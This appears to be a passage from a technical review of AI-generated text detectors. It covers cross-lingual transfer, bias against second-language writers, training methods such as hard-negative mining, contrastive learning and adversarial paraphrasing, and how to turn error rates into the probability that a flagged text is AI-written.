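Style features have no shared space of this kind, so they transfer less directly. The sentence "The apple is on the table" has a Gunning Fog readability score of 0.4 × (6 + 0) = 2.4, because it has six words and none has three syllables. The Spanish version, "La manzana está en la mesa", also has six words, but "manzana" has three syllables, so the score is 0.4 × (6 + 16.7) = 9.1. Russian has no articles and leaves out "is", so the sentence becomes "Yabloko na stole" and scores 14.5, about the same as the chatbot-style brochure measured earlier.

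Other features also become less reliable in other languages. Spanish usually drops subject pronouns, so a low pronoun count means little. Finnish puts "in my house" into one word, "talossani", which raises the type-token ratio. Chinese has no spaces between words and uses a different character as a full stop, so a program written for English may treat a whole essay as one sentence. Developers can choose new features and train new weights for each language, but they need labelled texts in that language. This approach can work well, as a Spanish entry that nearly won the AuTexTification contest showed.

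### Transfer between languages in news articles

Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023), in *MULTITuDE*, tested how well detectors transfer to other languages. They collected 7,992 human-written news articles in 11 languages and gave the headlines to eight generators, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA 65B, which produced 66,089 articles. They fine-tuned four multilingual models, three of them encoders, on English, Spanish or Russian articles, with a separate detector for each generator. The table gives the average macro-F1 on six of the test languages. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

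| Trained on | English | German | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| English, three times as many texts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

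Detectors transferred well between closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Russian and Ukrainian. English was a poor language to train on. Detectors trained on Spanish did better than those trained on English, even on German and Dutch, which are related to English. Macko and colleagues suggest that English gives unusual results because it dominates the pretraining data of both generators and detectors.

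Russian was the best training language for Arabic, which is harder to explain because the two languages are unrelated. The researchers suspect that the models treat Latin and non-Latin scripts differently, although Russian's lead over Spanish was not statistically significant. They did not check the generated texts in detail for leftover artefacts, so the models may instead have learned shortcuts such as stray line breaks, which look the same in Russian and Arabic.

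The best single detector, a multilingual DeBERTa trained on all three languages and all eight generators, had an AUROC of 0.96 across the 11 languages, but it flagged 26% of the human articles as AI-generated. XLM-RoBERTa flagged 42%. The collection has about eight AI texts for every human one, and the threshold was the default 0.5, so the threshold problem described in the previous section probably explains many of these false positives. The 2023 version of GPTZero flagged only 2% of the human articles but missed 94% of the AI ones.

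### Short posts and languages with little text

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) moves the same research group's work from news to social media. The group took about 58,000 human posts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and had seven generators paraphrase each post three times. The posts are short, with a median length of 9 to 18 words depending on the platform.

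Fine-tuned detectors did well. XLM-RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.955, and the much larger Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned the same way, had 0.977, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for zero-shot detectors. But at a threshold meant to give a 5% FPR, macro-F1 was only 0.78 for XLM-RoBERTa and 0.87 for Llama, so even the best detectors still made many mistakes.

Four of the 22 languages were missing from the training texts. XLM-RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.96 on Slovak, 0.91 on Slovenian, 0.88 on Irish and 0.78 on Scottish Gaelic. Slovak and Slovenian have close relatives in the training data (Czech and Croatian), while Irish and Gaelic have none. The larger Llama 3 8B did better on Irish (0.94) and Gaelic (0.90). The Gaelic figures are imprecise because the test had only 219 Gaelic posts, about 27 of them written by people.

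Detectors made for English can do worse than chance on other languages. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had an AUROC of 0.52 on English posts and 0.13 on Hungarian ones, which means it gave a human-written Hungarian post a higher AI score than an AI-generated one about 87% of the time.

Macko and colleagues also repeated the three-language experiment on Telegram posts, keeping the total number of training texts the same. Detectors trained on English averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on English, 0.97 on Hungarian and 0.73 on Chinese. Hungarian is unrelated to English, so some languages must be easier for detectors than others, whatever their family. Training on a mixture of English, Spanish and Russian raised the Chinese score to 0.86.

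Most of that gain came from models like Llama, which generate text from left to right. For the other models, including both encoders, training on the mixture was not significantly better than training on a single language for any test language. In the news experiment, the mixed training set was three times the size of the Spanish and Russian ones, which may explain part of its advantage. The benefit of mixing languages is therefore less certain for encoders than the news results suggest.

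### Translating the training texts

A developer with no labelled texts in a language can translate some from English. In *Towards a Robust Detection of Language Model Generated Text*, Antoun, Mouilleron and colleagues (2023) used Google's translation service to translate the English part of HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers described earlier, into French. They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa and CamemBERTa, an encoder pretrained only on French, and tested both on texts that were not translated from HC3.

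| French test texts | True author | CamemBERTa correct | XLM-RoBERTa correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 answers by ChatGPT, written in French | AI | 99% | 95% |
| 106 answers by Bing's chatbot, written in French | AI | 92% | 77% |
| Sentences from *Le Monde* | Human | 99% | 99% |
| Question-and-answer pages from the web | Human | 89% | 95% |
| 61 answers by people imitating a chatbot's style | Human | 34% | 59% |

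Detectors trained on translated texts could still catch text that ChatGPT wrote directly in French. Antoun and colleagues suspect that some of the web pages were themselves machine translations, which may explain the detectors' errors on them. On pages from government sites, which are less likely to be translations, CamemBERTa's accuracy rose to 96%.

The worst result has more to do with writing style than with French. The detector had learned to separate ChatGPT's lecturing tone from casual forum answers, so it misclassified careful, impersonal explanations by people as ChatGPT's. Native French training texts with the same contrast in style would probably have produced the same failure.

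Antoun and colleagues did not train a matching detector on native French, so their results can't show how much translating the training data reduces accuracy. Chatbots can write the AI half of the data directly in any widely used language, so translation now saves work only on the human half. Translating that half is riskier, because the detector then has no examples of text that people wrote in that language.

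### The 2025 multilingual contest

*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested transfer with much more data. The multilingual training set had 674,083 texts in nine languages, merged from HC3, MAGE and the SemEval-2024 contest data. The test set had 151,425 texts in 15 languages, and the organisers kept six of those languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Norwegian and Vietnamese) out of all the earlier data.

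The organisers' XLM-RoBERTa baseline scored a macro-F1 of 0.95 on texts like those in its training set and 0.74 on the test set. Only seven teams beat it, and the winner, Grape, scored 0.79 with an ensemble of small fine-tuned language models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores fall significantly on languages absent from training, but their baseline's accuracy averaged 81% on the six new languages and 74% on the other nine, with each language weighted equally. Those nine include Dutch and Spanish, which appeared only in texts used for checking systems. They were the baseline's best languages, at 93% and 91%.

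The genre and the generators changed along with the language, and these differences probably mattered more than the language itself, so the results don't show that training on a language hurts. The Russian and Arabic tests included summaries, for example, whereas every summary in the training data was in English. On Italian, which was one of the training languages, the baseline and 18 of the teams all scored 52.9%, almost certainly because they gave nearly every Italian text the same label.

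The winner's accuracy also varied widely between languages. Grape was 94% accurate on Chinese but 52% on Hindi and 56% on Kazakh, where the baseline scored 71% and 83%. Chinese, Urdu and Russian made up 80% of the test, so poor results in languages with less test data barely affected the ranking. The third-placed team, Nota AI, built a separate detector for unfamiliar languages that combined word probabilities from several language models with a multilingual encoder. It averaged 80% on the six new languages, about the same as the baseline.

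### Do detectors flag second-language writers more often?

The best-known evidence on second-language writers comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023 they ran seven public detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and all dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. The detectors were Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT.

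On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays as AI-generated. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. The 18 essays were significantly more predictable to GPT-2 than the other TOEFL essays, which supports the researchers' explanation that the detectors penalise a limited vocabulary.

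Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the share flagged fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the words in the eighth-graders' essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is weaker evidence because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so under some conventions a detector was right to flag them. The first is stronger because the essays were flagged less often after an AI had edited them.

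The TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders differed in age as well as first language, and they answered different questions. Exam candidates also often practise standard phrases and structures. Liang and colleagues note that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2.

Later studies on much larger samples found little or no bias. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for graduate-school applicants. The study used 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT on 50 questions. The best detector was nearly 100% accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. It used measures of grammar and style, plus perplexity under GPT-2, the same kind of measure that Liang and colleagues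 blame for the bias.

Zu and colleagues, also at ETS, used 5,745 human essays from an English-proficiency test taken mostly by second-language writers. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the same 20 questions at similar lengths, and added typing errors to the AI essays so that a detector could not treat mistakes as a sign of human writing. The table shows their results alongside those for the 91 TOEFL essays, including Verma and colleagues' results described earlier.

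| Detector | Human essays tested | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone (Verma and colleagues) | The 91 TOEFL essays | 87% |
| Seven public detectors (Liang and colleagues) | The 91 TOEFL essays | 61% on average |
| Ghostbuster (Verma and colleagues) | The 91 TOEFL essays | 25% |
| Style features and perplexity (Zu and colleagues) | 1,000 essays from the test used in training | 1.4% to 4.1% |
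| Fine-tuned RoBERTa (Zu and colleagues) | 1,000 essays from the test used in training | 0.1% to 0.9% |

The ranges cover different choices of training data. The gap between the top and bottom of the table probably exists because the ETS detectors were trained on human essays answering the same questions. If many of those essays have low perplexity, training gives it less weight as evidence of AI. The public detectors were trained on other kinds of writing or used a general threshold. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, also from ETS, argues that fixed questions, time limits and a large stock of genuine essays make AI text easier to detect in exams than elsewhere. A teacher who sets a new essay question every week lacks these advantages.

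The 2025 contest better shows how a fine-tuned encoder does without second-language student essays in its training data. The English track trained on student essays by native speakers, but its test included 24,700 essays written for IELTS or another English exam, or generated by models in the same format. The RoBERTa baseline was 63% accurate on these essays and 92% accurate on peer reviews, a genre with close matches in the training data. Four teams exceeded 80% on the IELTS essays, and the best reached 90%. The organisers attribute the lower accuracy to the change from native to second-language writers, but the AI essays came from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, and these new generators may also have contributed.

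Text length matters too. Turnitin tested its detector on first- and second-language writers and found a small, non-significant difference in FPR on texts of at least 300 words, the shortest its product accepts. It attributes errors on shorter texts to the detector having too little evidence. Turnitin was testing its own product, and a real difference can be non-significant if the sample is small. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British think tank HEPI, mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine assignments, but that is too few texts to establish that the rate is close to zero.

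Second-language writers also have more reason than others to ask a chatbot to correct their English. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* points out that earlier fairness studies compared only fully human with fully AI texts, omitting human writing edited with AI. A detector that never flags unaided second-language writing could still flag these writers more often, because more of them use AI to correct their grammar. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the school allows such help.

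The 61% figure is a poor estimate of the FPR of today's fine-tuned encoders. Zu and colleagues show that an encoder can keep its FPR below 1% on second-language writing when its training data includes plenty of such writing. They left comparisons between groups for later work, so their results don't show whether second-language writers get the same FPR as native speakers.

A detector can have a low overall FPR and still often flag second-language writers wrongly. Suppose 10% of a university's students write in a second language, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of their essays and 0.5% of everyone else's. Its overall FPR is 0.95%, so the seller can truthfully advertise a rate below 1%, but second-language writers would receive more than half of the false accusations.

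## Which training methods make a detector generalise better?

Suitable training data kept the ETS detectors from flagging many second-language writers, and it also helps detectors handle unfamiliar genres and generators. Other methods change the training loss, edit the encoder's vectors, or replace the encoder with a much larger model.

A fair test of a training method compares it with a plain detector that uses the same encoder, is fine-tuned with cross-entropy on the same texts, and has an equally well-chosen threshold. Many published gains come from comparisons with a weaker detector, such as one trained on older text or left at its default threshold.

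### Varied and matched data

Training on a mixture of generators and genres favours clues that work widely, because a clue that works for only one is little use on the rest. *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2025) describes a baseline trained only on multilingual news and social-media posts. At an FPR of 5%, it caught none of the AI texts in two unfamiliar collections. The best detector trained on an expanded mixture caught 52% in one and 83% in the other. But variety doesn't guarantee success, as the RoBERTa that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on text from all 23 of their models still missed a third of the texts from one of them.

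A detector trained on a large collection can still learn a shortcut if the human and AI texts differ in subject or length. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company that sells the Pangram detector tries to prevent this. For each human text, it uses a "mirror prompt" to have a language model write a text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt includes the restaurant's name and the review's star rating and word count. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the human essay, then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts also make the model start with the human author's opening sentences, which brings its style closer to the original.

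Emi and Spero don't compare mirrored data with unmatched data, but Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues ran a similar comparison (*Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, 2024). They trained a detector on Reddit posts by people and by older language models, then tested it on Amazon reviews. When the human and AI training posts matched in topic and length, their published scores imply that the detector caught about 69% of the AI reviews, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. It caught about 54% when only the topics matched and 53% when neither did. Most of the benefit therefore came from matching length, which the detector otherwise used as a shortcut.

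### Hard-negative mining

Adding more ordinary texts eventually stops helping. Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, but accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 texts per genre and stayed at or below 98% even with a million texts in total. After a short period of training, the detector scored most texts correctly and confidently, so their loss was close to zero and they hardly changed the model's parameters.

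Hard-negative mining retrains a detector on human texts that it wrongly labelled as AI. The developers train a first detector, run it on the whole pool of human documents, and pick up to 10,000 false positives from each genre. They generate an AI mirror of each one, add both texts to the training set and retrain, repeating the cycle until the detector stops improving. The table shows the false positive rate on human documents held out of training and mining.

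| Genre | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Second-language English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email (not in the training data) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average of ten genres | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The rate for email is the most relevant to generalisation, because the detector had not trained on email. But Emi and Spero give a different figure elsewhere, an FPR of 0.8% after mining on emails from the energy company Enron. The before-and-after comparison also covers only human texts, and any detector can lower its FPR by raising its threshold. In a separate test, Pangram did have high recall, catching more than 99.6% of the texts from each of seven open models absent from its training data at an FPR of 1%. One of these, Vicuna, was trained on users' conversations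 with ChatGPT, so its style probably resembled text Pangram had trained on.

Outside tests of later versions also found a low FPR. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT came out. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but they made many more errors when "mixed" labels also counted as flags. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 misjudged about 4% of texts in which a person had written up a chatbot's ideas.

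Pangram's recall has held up less well. Version 3.3.2 missed about a third of the rewritten abstracts in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, and Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark, compared with 36% for an open detector. Mining may partly explain this, since it searches for human texts that the detector gets wrong but not for AI texts that it misses. None of these tests included a version of Pangram trained without mining, so they support the training recipe as a whole rather than any one part.

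### Contrastive learning

Cross-entropy loss trains a detector to classify each text correctly as human or AI. Contrastive learning instead trains the encoder to give similar vectors to texts that belong together and different vectors to texts that don't.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, treat each language model as an author with a style of its own. For each text, training minimises this loss:

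L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sₖ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the text's average similarity to its "positives", the texts that should be close to it, and each sₖ is its similarity to one "negative", a text that should be far away. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A lower temperature τ makes the loss react more sharply to differences in similarity, which puts more emphasis on the closest negatives.

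Suppose τ is 0.5, the average similarity to the positives is 0.8, and there are two negatives with similarities of 0.3 and −0.1. The fraction is 4.95 / (4.95 + 1.82 + 0.82), or 0.65, so the loss is 0.43. If the first negative had a similarity of 0.7, the loss would be 0.69, and training would push that text away.

DeTeCtive trains its encoder with contrastive losses. For a human text, the positives are other human texts and the negatives are AI texts. An AI text has three such losses. For a text by the smallest LLaMA model, the first loss pulls it towards other texts by the same model, the second towards texts by larger LLaMA models, and the third towards all other AI texts. The encoder thereby learns how closely the sources of the texts are related. DeTeCtive also trains with a cross-entropy loss. To classify a new text, it finds the closest vectors in a database of training texts and uses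 their labels, rather than the output of the classification layer.

The researchers tested this on MAGE. The table gives balanced accuracy. The second row is calculated from the error rates that the MAGE paper reports for its fine-tuned Longformer after resetting the threshold.

| Detector | Unseen generators | Unseen genres |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, default threshold | 86.6% | 68.4% |
| Longformer, threshold reset | 87.7% | 81.7% |
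| DeTeCtive | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| DeTeCtive with labelled texts from the new source | 93.0% | 89.6% |

Guo and colleagues report that DeTeCtive gains 14 points over the first row on unseen genres. Resetting Longformer's threshold gives almost the same gain, but it requires a few texts from the new genre, which DeTeCtive does not need. DeTeCtive's gain on unseen generators is smaller but more convincing, because resetting the threshold barely helps there. The result in the last row comes from adding labelled texts from the new genre or generator to the database without retraining, so it is no longer a test on an unseen source.

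DeTeCtive also did well on data that another group built for the SemEval-2024 contest. Its balanced accuracy was 98.4% on the English track, compared with 88.7% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and 93.4% on the multilingual track, compared with 80.0%. Contest entrants had to submit without knowing what the test contained, so a comparison with their scores would favour DeTeCtive.

The family tree accounts for only part of the benefit. On familiar MAGE texts, replacing it with a simple split between human and AI text lowered balanced accuracy from 96.2% to 94.2%. Using the classification layer instead of the nearest neighbours lowered it to 93.2%.

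Averages over generators can also hide weak spots. According to *Breaking the Generator Barrier* (2026), a BERT classifier's accuracy on MAGE ranged from 70.5% for Google's FLAN-T5 models to 98.1% for the BigScience project's models. *FAID* (2025) notes that DeTeCtive has no category for texts that people and models write together, and extends contrastive training to cover them.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

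When a new generator appears, a developer may have plenty of its text but no labels for it. Domain adaptation uses this text to reduce the difference between the original training data and the new data.

*ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector on labelled news articles from one generator (the source) and unlabelled articles from another (the target). Its loss has three parts. Cross-entropy trains RoBERTa to classify the source articles. A contrastive loss, which needs no labels and so applies to both sets, moves each article's vector closer to that of a copy with some words replaced by synonyms. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the average source and target vectors, after a mapping that also captures differences in spread and shape. Reducing this distance makes the two sets overlap, so a boundary learned on one is more likely to work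 on the other.

This could go wrong if the two sets contain different shares of AI text. Making the averages match would then push some human articles towards AI ones. Developers usually don't know what share of their unlabelled text is AI-generated.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 30 source-target pairings of six generators, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The average F1 score was 59 for a RoBERTa trained only on the source, 79 for ConDA, and 93 for a RoBERTa trained on labelled target articles. ConDA beat the source-only detector in 25 pairings and did worse in three, with changes ranging from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 77. Some of the largest gains may reflect a better threshold, because the source-only detector had F1 scores as low as 4, which suggests that it labelled nearly everything human.

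The ConDA paper's main claim is that its detector comes within 0.8% of a fully supervised one. That figure matches the gap in AUROC if you choose the best of the five sources for each target, which a developer could not do without labelled target texts. ConDA can help a lot, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it will, because its results vary with the source. On news articles by ChatGPT, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 and averaged 0.73, while the zero-shot detector DetectGPT scored 0.77.

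### Training against a paraphraser

Rewording AI text with a second model can often evade a detector. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a detector and a paraphraser against each other. The paraphraser rewrites AI text, and its reward is the probability the detector assigns to the result being human-written. The detector trains on human texts, the original AI texts and the paraphrased ones, so its examples get harder as the paraphraser improves. Because each human text comes with two AI texts, the loss gives each AI text half the weight of a human text.

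The table gives the average AUROC over four kinds of text and eight generators. For the second column, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the text, and RADAR was not trained against it.

| Detector | Original AI text | Paraphrased AI text |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 | 0.900 | 0.627 |
| Token ranks (zero-shot) | 0.904 | 0.426 |
| Entropy (zero-shot) | 0.472 | 0.651 |

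Paraphrasing didn't change RADAR's score, but it was slightly worse than the best alternatives on unaltered text. RoBERTa was trained on GPT-2's text and RADAR on text from newer models, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. A plain RoBERTa trained on the same newer text would have been a better baseline.

How well RADAR transferred depended heavily on which generator it was trained on. When Hu and colleagues trained it on Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, its AUROC on LLaMA's text was 95% of what a detector trained on LLaMA achieved. When they trained it on LLaMA and tested it on Vicuna's text, the equivalent figure was 68%.

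In tests by other researchers, RADAR kept its advantage over RoBERTa but not over zero-shot methods. *WaveDetect* reports average AUROCs on RAID of 0.83 for RADAR, 0.60 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.84 for the zero-shot method Binoculars. On text from successive versions of four newer models, RADAR scored between 0.73 and 0.79, RoBERTa between 0.31 and 0.69, and Fast-DetectGPT, a faster zero-shot version of DetectGPT, between 0.74 and 0.80.

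RADAR also does worse on shorter text. Its average AUROC in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) was about 0.96 on paragraphs but 0.86 on single sentences, and it did worst on text from Claude.

### Removing harmful directions

Some of the information in an encoder's vectors concerns the topic or genre of a text, and a classifier can use it as a shortcut. One solution is to delete that information before training the classifier. If z is a text's vector and P(z) is the part of it that lies along a harmful direction, the edited vector is

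ẑ = z − P(z)

If a vector is (3, 4) and the harmful direction lies along the first axis, removing that direction gives (0, 4). The first number is 0 in every edited vector, so a classifier trained on them can't use it.

In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) tried several ways to choose what to delete. First, they trained a classifier on one genre, tested it on another, and checked which of the vector's numbers they could remove without hurting the result. Second, they switched off some of the encoder's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out self-attention. Third, they erased a grammatical concept, such as the overall structure of a sentence, so that no weighted sum of the remaining numbers could recover it.

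The human texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and GPT-3 and GPT-4o wrote the AI versions. The table gives the average accuracy of classifiers trained on one genre and generator and tested on the others. Phi-2, a Microsoft language model, is much larger than either encoder.

| Change to the vectors | RoBERTa | BERT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 71.1% | 86.7% |
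| Sentence structure erased | 73.1% | 70.9% | 86.1% |
| Selected numbers removed | 72.8% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Selected attention heads removed | 79.2% | 73.1% | – |

The largest gains depended on information that a developer would not have about a new source. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the attention heads using samples from all the genres and generators in the test, and chose the numbers in the vectors using two of the three genres. On the SemEval data, the same selections did about as well as unedited vectors. Erasing sentence structure, which required no information about the new source, improved RoBERTa by three points and did not improve BERT.

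The baseline was also weak. It was a logistic regression on vectors from an encoder without fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether editing would help a fine-tuned detector. Erasing information about sentence structure often helped transfer, probably because human and AI sentences differ in structure in ways that vary by genre. But erasing the information needed to spot errors in word order made transfer between generators worse.

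### A few examples and a style vector

Rivera Soto and colleagues avoid training on AI text. They use an encoder trained on Reddit comments by five million people to recognise when two sets of comments have the same author. Its contrastive training pairs comments that one person wrote at different times, which encourages it to ignore topics and capture lasting writing habits. To detect a new model's text, a user collects a few samples of the model's writing, converts them into a style vector, and measures its cosine similarity to the vector of the text being tested.

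One test used ten short texts as the sample of a model's writing and another ten as the group to classify, each text at most 128 tokens long. The style-vector detector caught about 92% of the AI-written groups, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. A few-shot method built on RoBERTa and trained on AI text caught about 90%. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which had no samples of the new model's writing, caught about 18%. Much of the gain over a fixed detector therefore comes from having samples of the right model's writing, and the style vector adds a little.

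Ten short texts by one author add up to several pages, which might suit a moderator checking a suspicious account. With only one short text and a mixture of models in the sample, the share caught fell to about 37%.

Using style vectors in an ordinary classifier did not solve the problem of new generators. The researchers trained one classifier on style vectors and one based on RoBERTa, using text from GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, then tested both on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On the familiar models, the RoBERTa classifier caught about 93% of the AI texts and the style classifier 71%, again averaged over FPRs up to 1%. On the newer models, both caught about 8%.

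Topic can also leak into a style vector, since each person tends to write about the same subjects. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) tries to separate style from topic by training a model to recover a text from its paraphrase and a style vector. The paraphrase already supplies the meaning, so the style vector only has to supply what the paraphrase lost.

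### Larger models and stronger baselines

In experiments by Kuznetsov and colleagues, switching from RoBERTa to Phi-2 raised accuracy by 17 points, more than any edit to RoBERTa's vectors did. Fine-tuned language models have also outperformed encoders in other studies. For example, Llama 3 8B did better than XLM-RoBERTa in multilingual tests on social-media posts.

*SnapJudge* (2026) is a recent example, a set of detectors for scientific writing with 9 billion parameters each. On four benchmarks from other research groups, including part of RAID, the version for plain text detected between 82% and 100% of the AI texts, with an FPR of at most 0.02%. This is strong evidence of generalisation, but the paper does not include a small encoder trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from size. Larger models can still learn shortcuts. The developers suspect that their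 version for LaTeX, the markup language of mathematical papers, partly relies on the symbols a generator uses to mark formulas, which differ between models. Each detector is also about 70 times as large as RoBERTa, so it needs more compute to run.

Some of the reported advantage of specialised detectors may come from comparing them with poorly trained plain ones. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fine-tuned a large RoBERTa on MAGE with no special loss or architecture. RoBERTa read at most 512 tokens of each text, while Longformer could read 4,096. Even so, RoBERTa's AUROC was only slightly lower than Longformer's on familiar texts (0.982 against 0.990) and was higher on paraphrased texts (0.782 against 0.750). DeTeCtive's advantage on familiar MAGE texts is too large to explain by poor baseline training, since its balanced accuracy was 96.2% and the large RoBERTa's was 89.2%.

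*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) questions how much fine-tuning helps a detector generalise. On held-out generators, a simple classifier that used about 25 labelled examples per class and an encoder without fine-tuning scored 0.893, while a detector fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts scored 0.831. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained encoder's vectors already contain a measure of how typical a text is, and that this measure transfers to new generators. Fine-tuning strengthens it and adds clues specific to the training data, but those clues helped little with new generators.

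If that is right, the methods that generalise best may also be the most likely to flag people who write conventionally.

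## How far can a detector's verdict on a single text be trusted?

True and false positive rates measure how often a detector flags texts already known to be AI-generated or human-written. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that AI wrote it, which also depends on how common AI-generated essays are.

### From error rates to a probability

Take 10,000 essays, 5% of them AI-generated, and a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 450 of the 500 AI essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so 450 of the 545 flags are right, or 83%. If only 1% of the essays are AI-generated, it flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, and 48% of the flags are right. With π for the share of AI texts, Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

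P(AI | flag) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

A flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by TPR/FPR, which is 90 for this detector. In the first example, the flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 90:19. The table gives, for four detectors, the probability that a flagged text is AI-generated.

| Share of AI texts | TPR 90%, FPR 1% | TPR 99%, FPR 1% | TPR 90%, FPR 0.1% | TPR 26%, FPR 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
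| 1% | 48% | 50% | 90% | 3% |
| 5% | 83% | 84% | 98% | 13% |
| 20% | 96% | 96% | 99.6% | 42% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 74% |

Cutting a detector's false positive rate by a factor of ten greatly raises the probability that a flagged text is AI-generated, while catching nearly all the AI texts barely raises it.

The last column shows the error rates of a real detector, which OpenAI released on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports these rates for a deliberately hard set of English texts. OpenAI advised against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision. It also warned that some text carries no evidence of who or what wrote it, since a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

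When a higher share of texts is AI-generated, each flag is more likely to be correct, but an honest student's risk of a false flag stays the same. If half of the 10,000 essays are AI-generated, the first detector still flags 50 human ones. The risk also grows with the number of essays a student writes. At an FPR of 1%, a student who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Applicants to selective programmes face the same problem on a smaller scale. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found higher false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram when it counted applicants instead of essays. The formula also needs an FPR that applies to the writer's group. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of second-language essays, and 5% of the essays are AI-generated, a flag on a second-language essay is right only 49% of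 the time.

Checking a flagged essay with a second detector helps less than it seems to, because detectors tend to fail on the same texts. If their errors were independent, two flags would multiply the odds that the essay is AI-generated by 90 × 90. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays on average. With independent errors, at most about three essays would have been flagged by all seven, but 18 were.

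### Why a score of 0.99 need not mean 99%

If a detector is calibrated, 99% of the texts it scores at 0.99 are AI-generated. Training with cross-entropy pushes a detector towards calibration, but only for the mixture of texts in its training data.

If a detector is trained on equal numbers of human and AI texts and is perfectly calibrated on that mixture, a score of 0.99 raises the odds that a text is AI-generated from 1:1 to 99:1. In a class where 1% of the essays are AI-generated, the odds start at 1:99, so the same score means a 50% chance that the essay is AI-generated. Where 5% are AI-generated, it means an 84% chance. Anyone who knows the share of AI texts can make this correction, but few teachers know it.

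Overconfidence on unfamiliar texts is harder to correct. OpenAI warned that its classifier could be extremely confident and wrong on texts unlike its training data. In *Who Writes What*'s tests on the RAID benchmark, a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's output gave 10.4% of the human texts a score above 0.95.

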